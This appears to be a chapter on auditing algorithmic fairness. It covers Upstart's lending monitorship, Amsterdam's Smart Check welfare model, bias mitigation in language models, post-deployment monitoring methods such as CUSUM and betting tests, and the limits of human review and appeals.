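Upstart is a US lending platform whose model estimates risk for partner banks and investors, using borrowers' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that applicants who had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities were charged more than similar applicants who had not. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, which published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

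Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. At some colleges, at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, and Upstart also adjusted for differences between these colleges and the rest. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

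The monitor, Relman Colfax, then looked for proxies. Its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes training simple models to predict borrowers' sex and age from Upstart's inputs. The monitor scored the predictions using F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate and runs from 0 to 1. The score for predicting sex rose from 0.649 with informed guessing to at most 0.748 with the inputs, which the monitor considered a small gain. The score for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older rose from 0.062 to 0.557.

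Inputs that reveal age may still have a legitimate use, so the monitor trained Upstart's model on younger and older borrowers separately. The age-related inputs still improved predictions within at least one group, where they could not merely be distinguishing old from young, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not acting solely as proxies for age. Upstart caps some time-related inputs to reveal less about age, and it agreed to cap some further. An earlier report had found no likely proxies for race or national origin. But the method tests inputs individually and can miss a proxy that the model creates by combining them, which is a serious gap because machine learning is particularly good at finding combinations.

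Upstart's model passed the proxy tests, but its outcomes were still unequal. The impact ratio for approvals of Black applicants, whose exact value is confidential, was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking an alternative model. The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and training settings and concentrated on two of the resulting models. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using. Errors are given in points on Upstart's own confidential measure.

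| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, although the monitor found signs that it overestimated defaults. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions.

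### The dispute over "comparable" accuracy

Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but rejected the monitor's test of whether an alternative model is accurate enough. The monitor measured how much the existing model's average error would vary between sets of test data. It found a standard error of 10 points and treated any alternative within 10 points as comparable, arguing that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty by using the model. Upstart instead ran both models on the same data and measured the difference between them.

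The two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model's error on five sets of loans is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is five points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 passes the monitor's test. But the alternative fails Upstart's test because it did worse on every set.

Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, because variation that affects both models cancels out, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. In one experiment, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points higher than a baseline model's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points higher on later loans. Relman Colfax cautions that it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have made the alternative look more accurate than it was.

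The monitor's interval is a poor measure of whether a loss matters, because it depends on how the tests are run. With 15 test sets instead of five, the monitor calculated an interval of about 5 points instead of 10. The loss a lender should tolerate doesn't change because it has run more tests. A fixed tolerance, based on the losses the lender accepts elsewhere, would be easier to defend. Upstart generally doesn't replace a model for an improvement of less than one point, so it would have little reason to object to a loss smaller than that, but this argument doesn't cover Model 2's loss of 4.8 points.

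A better argument for Model 2 is that the monitor found it essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone. Upstart's measure combined the risk of default with the risk of early repayment, which costs investors interest. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* reports that creditworthiness is the only business objective US courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending, and repaying early is not a sign of poor credit. Relman Colfax considers the range of legitimate business interests unsettled, so a court might still have sided with Upstart.

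Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme with lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it. Upstart says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this, so it is unclear whether Black applicants benefited. According to the final report, lenders that insist on exactly equal accuracy will rarely or never adopt a fairer model, no matter how elaborate their testing is. The reports called for regulators to clarify the standard, but the US consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules.

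### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

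Amsterdam's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, calling the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

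The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, and the city ran further tests for it on data that could not legally leave the building. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Applicants without Dutch citizenship | Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
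| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But that measure depends on how many people in each group need investigating. In this data, caseworkers appear to have judged that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants did. If the city had brought both groups to 15% on its chosen measure, applicants with nothing wrong would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch, and 28% if they were Dutch. The false positive rate, in the third row, better measures what happens to people who have done nothing wrong.

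The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applicants who had needed no investigation. This nearly eliminated the gap on the city's measure but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made matters worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, a bias the city had not checked for.

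In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The biases had reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

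The model flagged too many people for investigation because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Investigators had found more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. The weights may have suited the old cases but not the new applicants, and chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant.

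In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, and later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm. The team had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision was right, mainly because the model was also ineffective, so there was no benefit to weigh against the bias. But it sent applicants back to caseworkers, and the city's analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists equal treatment and effectiveness among its advantages.

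### Instructions and internal changes in language models

An employer that uses a language model usually can't retrain it, but can tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions did not prevent gaps in their hiring tests when the prompt described a real company. Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but it returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

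The researchers then changed the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They recorded the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. The edit moves each activation to a neutral point along that direction:

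v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about Black people average 3 and texts about White people average 1, the edit sets every activation's position along u to 2 and changes nothing else about it.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B.

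This is good evidence that internal changes can be more reliable than instructions, but the study covered only Black and White candidates, and men and women. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed commercial model depend on the provider to apply it.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compared instructions with internal edits and found that reducing one bias can make others worse. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing a characteristic from a model does not guarantee fairness, because the characteristic may be entangled with information the task needs. It also warns that removing too little of the characteristic gives a false sense of protection. Even when a model's decisions look equal, hidden information about group could still affect them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests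 for this by adding the internal difference between groups back into the activations and counting how many credit decisions change.

Removing names from the input does not reliably prevent bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, changing details such as languages and hobbies. The models tested could infer ethnicity and sex from these details, and favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations may have increased the bias, so an employer can't assume that doing this will help.

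The simplest remedy may be to choose another model. Gao and colleagues found no racial or sex gap in GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026. An employer could use such results to shortlist models, but would still have to test each one on its own job applications.

### Equality by making people worse off

The lender at the start of this section could equalise its approval rates by cutting group A's from 60% to 42%. For every 1,000 applicants from group A, 180 would lose a loan, and nobody in group B would gain one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. It argues that the practice harms people without directly benefiting anyone, and can be justified only by valuing equality above everything else or by pointing to indirect benefits.

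Many fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so they allow levelling down, which means closing the gap by treating the better-off group worse. In Amsterdam's first test, the city could have closed the gap between citizens and non-citizens by wrongly flagging another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, which would have harmed them pointlessly. An organisation should therefore publish each group's rates before and after a remedy, and limit how much worse any group's treatment may become. Upstart's Model 2 would have done well on this check, since more Black applicants would have been approved and more people overall would have taken out loans.

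The objection is weaker when the supply is fixed. If an employer has ten jobs, offering fewer to one group means offering more to another, so somebody gains and the question is whether the new distribution is fairer. Indirect benefits can sometimes justify a temporary loss. An employer that suspends a video interview tool because it fails deaf applicants makes hiring slower for everyone, but gives the supplier a strong reason to fix it. This justification requires a deadline for the repair and a realistic prospect that the tool will then work for deaf applicants too.

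## Monitoring after deployment

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Drift, a change over time in the system, its inputs or the people it affects, can make the findings out of date. The biases in Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model reversed when the city tried it on live applicants. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank so much between 2017 and 2022 that an audit of either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

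### How a result goes out of date

A disparity can change even when a system's outputs stay the same. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which determine tax bills and stay fixed for three years. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, if one home sold for twice as much as another, the assessor typically valued it at a 27% smaller share of its price, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. While the 2017 valuations were still in force, that figure fell to 23% because prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. A new machine-learning model brought no further improvement there in 2023, although it had removed about half of the same unfairness in Chicago in 2021. An auditor who checked only once could therefore have given the model credit or blame for the effects of changing house prices.

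Updating a model can also change a disparity. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals, then checked them every quarter for ten years. The pneumonia model became less accurate for all patients, but its accuracy fell more steeply for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibrating it whenever its overall performance declined helped both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. For hospital readmissions, the same procedure brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to near its original size.

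The pneumonia model's calibration gap between the sexes narrowed because its predictions got worse for men. Recalibration then helped men more than women and kept the gap from closing. Men made up 91% of the patients, so a check on overall performance mostly measured how well the model worked for men. A monitor should therefore record each group's figures as well as the gap between them, and someone should compare them again after every update.

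Staff can create a disparity even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a tool ranks 50 women and 50 men for a job, and recruiters read the top 50 applications, 25 from each group. When they get busier, they read only the top 20, which come from 6 women and 14 men. The impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.43, but a test of the model would not detect the change.

### What a working monitor contains

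Monitoring starts with a log, which should record the inputs to each decision, the system's output, the model version, the instructions and threshold in force, and the final decision. Without the final decision, the organisation can't tell whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from staff who override it, and it needs the model version to compare results before and after a change. It should add the true outcome when it becomes known, and keep data on group membership separately, where decision-makers can't see it.

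The organisation chooses its measures and sets an alarm limit for each, based on the tolerance it set before testing. The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants and receives 100 applications a week from each of two groups. Even if it treats the groups identically, the weekly gap in approval rates will be five percentage points or more about half the time. Over a quarter, with 1,300 applicants from each group, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. A five-point limit would therefore cause too many false alarms on weekly figures, but it is reasonable for quarterly ones.

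Waiting for a full quarter delays the discovery of a serious problem, so some monitors add up small excesses as they occur. In its usual form, a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gapₜ − limit − slack)

The slack stops tiny excesses over the limit from adding up. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a limit of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm when the sum passes 0.10. With these settings, a steady gap of 0.13 (13 percentage points) adds 0.02 at each reading and sets off the alarm at the sixth, while a gap of 0.25 sets it off at the first. The researchers tested this only on simulated drift. A lender with noisy weekly figures would need a higher alarm level, which it could choose by simulating a year of fair decisions and counting the false alarms.

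Software such as *FairMon* (2026) can calculate fairness measures on a live stream of decisions and plot them, but a person still has to respond. The organisation should name that person and a deputy, give them the power to pause the system, and set a deadline for investigations. Setting two limits on the gap between groups works better than setting one. Crossing the lower limit could start an investigation that must finish within two weeks, and crossing the higher one could suspend the tool until someone explains the gap. Organisations have little official help in choosing these limits. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods.

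### Meta's monitored housing adverts

The US government alleged that Facebook's delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. This unusually well-documented monitor compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience's advert views and 60% of a particular advert's views, the "variance" is 10%.

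Every four months, Meta reported the share of housing adverts within set limits, and a consulting firm checked the figures. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
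| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The monitor had fixed targets, a timetable and the backing of a court, whose oversight the Justice Department said would last until 27 June 2026. Its weakness was the measure it used. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that this measure counts views, so Meta could meet a target by showing an advert repeatedly to the same few women. The measure also gives an advert with a thousand views the same weight as one with a million, and it permits levelling down.

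The researchers ran pairs of identical adverts with and without the system. The system reduced variance, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Monitoring that also counted the individuals reached in each group would have detected this. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is good evidence that the arithmetic was correct but only weak evidence that the underlying data were accurate.

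### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An organisation that runs an ordinary significance test every week will probably find a disparity even if none exists, just as it would if it tested many groups at once. If the weekly tests are independent and use the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

Adding each week's decisions to the earlier ones and retesting the whole record lowers the chance of a false alarm over the year, because the results overlap, but the chance is still roughly a third.

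A Bonferroni correction would set the level for each test at 0.05/52, or about 0.001. This controls false alarms, but the auditor has to decide in advance how many tests to run. The correction also makes each test much weaker. A weekly test with an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the 5% level would have a 31% chance at the corrected level.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that an auditor can check after every decision and stop at any time. In the test, an imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each result before seeing it. If the system treats the groups equally, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the sceptic becomes rich, the system is probably treating the groups differently.

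Suppose the auditor looks at one applicant from each group at a time. The sceptic's wealth after t pairs is:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Y_A − Y_B)]

Y_A and Y_B are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The sceptic uses only earlier results to choose the stake, λₜ, which lies between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours group A, and a negative one that it favours B. Once the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% test, the auditor concludes that the groups' approval rates differ.

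The method works because, when approval rates are equal, Y_A − Y_B averages zero, so a bet leaves the sceptic's expected wealth unchanged. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit on false alarms holds even if the organisation checks every day.

Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the sceptic always stakes 0.2. Wealth grows by 20% when only the applicant from A succeeds, shrinks by 20% when only the applicant from B does, and otherwise stays the same. In 100 typical pairs, the first happens 36 times and the second 16 times, so the sceptic ends up with about $20:

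1.2³⁶ × 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 20

In practice, the sceptic doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts it as results arrive.

If the organisation accepts a gap of up to ε, the same approach works with Y_A − Y_B − ε in the formula, so the sceptic profits reliably only if the gap exceeds ε. A second game tests for a gap in the other direction, and the auditor rejects fairness if the sceptic multiplies the starting money by 40 in either game.

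Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an uncorrected test on each new batch produced far too many false alarms. A corrected version usually took longer than the betting test to detect real unfairness. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, the betting test detected the change while staying within its limit on false alarms.

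Small gaps still take a long time to find, since halving the gap more than quadruples the number of decisions the test may need. The test might also miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes. To compare true positive rates, an auditor must know which applicants were qualified, so the method doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes. A lender could use this test to establish that a gap is real and a CUSUM to detect that the gap has recently grown. For outside auditors who can only send queries to a model, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a related test designed to reach a conclusion with as few queries as possible.

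### Language models that change under the same name

Many organisations use a language model through a provider's online service and can ask for a dated version, but this doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a provider's ordinary operations can change the configuration an evaluator tested while the dated name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that outsiders can use the probabilities a model gives to possible next words to detect even one extra step of training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities.

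Facchini studied what such changes mean for an audit that an organisation already relies on. The task was to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each full run tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and added five more pitches in the last round. The three rounds totalled 248,400 requests.

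Founders from elite universities received more money on average in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across models from five providers. In the October round, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size and form of the preference were less stable. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could test again under the same name. Its average bonus for an elite education fell from €16,950 to €12,966 in a year. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement in DeepSeek's new model, because the elite bonus among founders who received funding fell from about €30,400 with the old model to €9,400 with the new one. But the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

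The original models also disappeared quickly, often with less notice than the provider's policy promised:

| Model tested in 2025 | What happened | Notice in policy | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None stated | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
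| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | 2–3 weeks | Only the removal date is documented |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The providers' stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash less than four weeks after the September test. It announced this in a changelog, which a customer checking only the model's answers would not have seen.

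### How far the findings go

The providers' own documents are strong evidence that they withdraw models, but the evidence that GPT-4.1's bias changed under the same name is weaker. Nine effects of education, gender, origin and university country, taken together, differed significantly between the two years. None differed significantly on its own in the strictest analysis, which corrected for the nine tests and allowed for the small number of founder names. A real change is plausible because the prompts were identical and the elite bonus barely changed in another run five weeks later, but the 2025 records don't show which model produced the answers.

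Some of the other changes could be noise. Claude Fable 5.1's elite bonus nearly doubled in five weeks, but Facchini reran each model only once and so can't say how much its results normally vary. Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor also span a year, so the differences could reflect the passage of time as well as the change of model. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those results don't independently confirm it.

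The study also uses a simulated task, in which a model decides on a pitch of about 60 words with no investor to overrule it and no money at stake. Preferring an elite degree is not necessarily unfair, and education is not a protected characteristic. The study is therefore better evidence about how long an audit result lasts than about discrimination in real investment.

Facchini proposes testing whole families of models, recording the exact version behind every response, and auditing again whenever a model changes. Testing families would show which biases tend to persist, but the size of the bias varied too much for an employer to learn whether its current model is within a five-point tolerance. The version record is worth requiring in any contract, but it would not be enough either, because Claude's results changed although the service reported the same model name both times. A deployer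 can detect such changes by sending the model the same few hundred test applications every week and checking whether its decisions change. It should also keep the exact wording of its instructions, so that it can rule out a change on its own side.

### Annual audits and audits triggered by events

An annual audit is easy to schedule and enforce, and it takes place whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. But if a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the year, an annual audit will find it six months late on average, by which time a tool that assesses 1,000 people a month will have assessed about 6,000. New York City's yearly audit rule for hiring tools allows this delay, and none of the notice periods Facchini found covers a full year.

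Audits triggered by events can be much quicker, but they depend on someone recognising the event. A provider may not announce a change, and a deployer that dislikes audits may decide that a change was too minor to count. Colorado's 2024 law combined scheduled and triggered audits by requiring an assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The state has since replaced it with a law that drops the assessments. Liu objects that even this combination misses changes outside the system, such as the changes in house prices that altered the fairness of Cook County's frozen valuations.

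The best arrangement is probably continuous monitoring with specific triggers, plus a full audit at least once a year as a backstop. The triggers need not all lead to the same amount of work:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model, a redirect or a retirement | The matched-case test, before switching if possible |
| Decisions on the fixed test applications change without notice | The matched-case test, and questions to the provider |
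| The organisation changes its instructions, threshold or use of the tool | The matched-case test and the comparison of real outcomes |
| Staff start overriding the tool much more or less often | The comparison of recommendations with final decisions |
| The mix of applicants or market prices shifts | Calibration and error rates for each group |
| A measure crosses its alarm limit | An investigation of the cause, then the tests that bear on it |

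The deployer should write these triggers down before it starts using the tool, with numbers where possible, such as a ten-point change in the override rate. It should also keep the old model available until the new one has passed. If the provider's notice is too short for that, the deployer needs a second model it has already tested, or enough staff to make the decisions without a model.

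## Human review, appeals and public trust

Organisations often defend an automated decision system by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool predicts the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The county stresses that its staff have full discretion over which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. That discretion is a safeguard only if staff notice when the tool is wrong and make a better decision themselves.

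### What oversight policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people must be free to use their own judgement, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The stricter policies assume that reviewers can recognise a bad recommendation, but Green argues that, according to most research, they can't do this reliably. People tend to defer to automated systems and check less carefully than they otherwise would, which researchers call automation bias. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be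 correct three times as often as they were.

Reviewers who overrule software often make the outcome worse. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder than making the prediction.

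The usual remedies have a poor record. In the studies Green cites, explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use the algorithm better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training people reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Green also objects that human review shifts the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. Courts can make a similar mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it anyway. But the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, so they have to be good enough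 to justify those changes.

This is a strong case against assuming that review works, but it doesn't show that review is useless. An evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Reviewers who lower accuracy on average may still catch gross mistakes, such as a file that belongs to someone else. Green would still allow human review, but would require agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned review works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. An auditor can likewise treat human review as another part of the system to test.

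### An experiment with biased hiring recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment led by the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They recruited people online to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, and analysed 1,526 shortlists from 528 of them. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, all with typically male names. Two equally qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him, so every valid shortlist had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

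Each participant first chose without any recommendations. They then saw three sets from a simulated AI system, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Simulated system | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Shortlists with a White majority |
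|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and followed severe bias about 90% of the time. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, they followed severe bias about 85% of the time.

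The candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the system. The results therefore don't establish that a recruiter would follow software's recommendation to shortlist someone unsuitable. They do show that a recommendation can settle a close decision, and recruiters make many of those. Participants also had no stake in the outcome. Professional recruiters might be more careful, although participants' hiring experience did not significantly affect the results.

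Reviewers' opinions of a system are a poor guide to how much it influences them. Participants who called the recommendations poor quality were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates when the system recommended only the other group for high-status jobs than when they saw no recommendations. An auditor therefore learns very little from staff who say they don't rely on the software.

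The researchers also tried a test of unconscious bias like those employers use in training. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about status. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies further research but not buying the training.

### What makes review effective

Having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation has the best experimental support. Green cites studies in which this improved decisions made with an algorithm's help. It also records what the reviewer would have decided alone. But it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so an organisation might reserve it for decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as stopping a benefit.

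A reviewer also needs information that the model lacks. Someone who sees only the score, or the same form that the model processed, has little basis for disagreeing. The Allegheny result supports this indirectly, because people who screen reports may know details of the allegation that the tool doesn't use. Such information is different from an explanation of the model, which many policies call for but which was unhelpful in the experiments.

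Review is pointless if the reviewer has no authority to overrule the system, but evidence from US judges shows that authority alone doesn't improve decisions. Procedures can also weaken that authority. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green considers this practice worth evaluating, but the requirement makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. An organisation could offset that by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of agreements.

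There is little evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether ten would have been better. But some workloads leave too little time for serious review. An employee who must get through 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which isn't enough to read a medical report or telephone the applicant.

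Override rates are easy to measure but hard to interpret. Guidance from European and British data protection authorities suggests that if staff agree with a system too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Yet a low override rate can mean that the reviewers are inattentive or that the system is accurate. What matters is whether the overrides are right:

errors after review = original errors − correct overrides + wrong overrides

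A review team that overrules an automated system more often can leave more errors than one that does so less often. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a team that overrules 100 of them but is right about only 20 raises the number of errors to 100 − 20 + 80 = 160. A team that overrules 40 and is right about 30 lowers it to 100 − 30 + 10 = 80.

An organisation can measure how much the software influences staff by hiding its recommendation in a random tenth of cases. This works even when the organisation doesn't know which overrides were right, as is often the case. If reviewers refuse 30% of the applicants marked "high risk" when they can't see the mark and 80% when they can, the mark is changing about half of those decisions. The organisation can also add invented files with known errors to the normal work and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. It should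 compare the results of both checks between groups, because staff may correct the system's mistakes more readily for some people than for others.

### Appeals as audit data

People affected by a decision often know things the organisation doesn't, for example that they never worked for the employer named in their file. Their appeals can reveal errors that ordinary testing would miss. But a low number of appeals doesn't mean there are few errors. Green notes that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. Some won't know that software was involved unless the law requires the organisation to tell them.

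Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 1% of the correctly refused ones do, the agency receives 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. It could truthfully announce that 98.6% of refused claimants did not appeal, although one refusal in ten was wrong. If it decides every appeal correctly, the 50 successful appeals show only that at least 0.5% of refusals were wrong.

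To estimate the true error rate, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. In this example, a sample of 400 would contain about 39 wrong refusals, which gives a rate of roughly 10%, plus or minus three percentage points.

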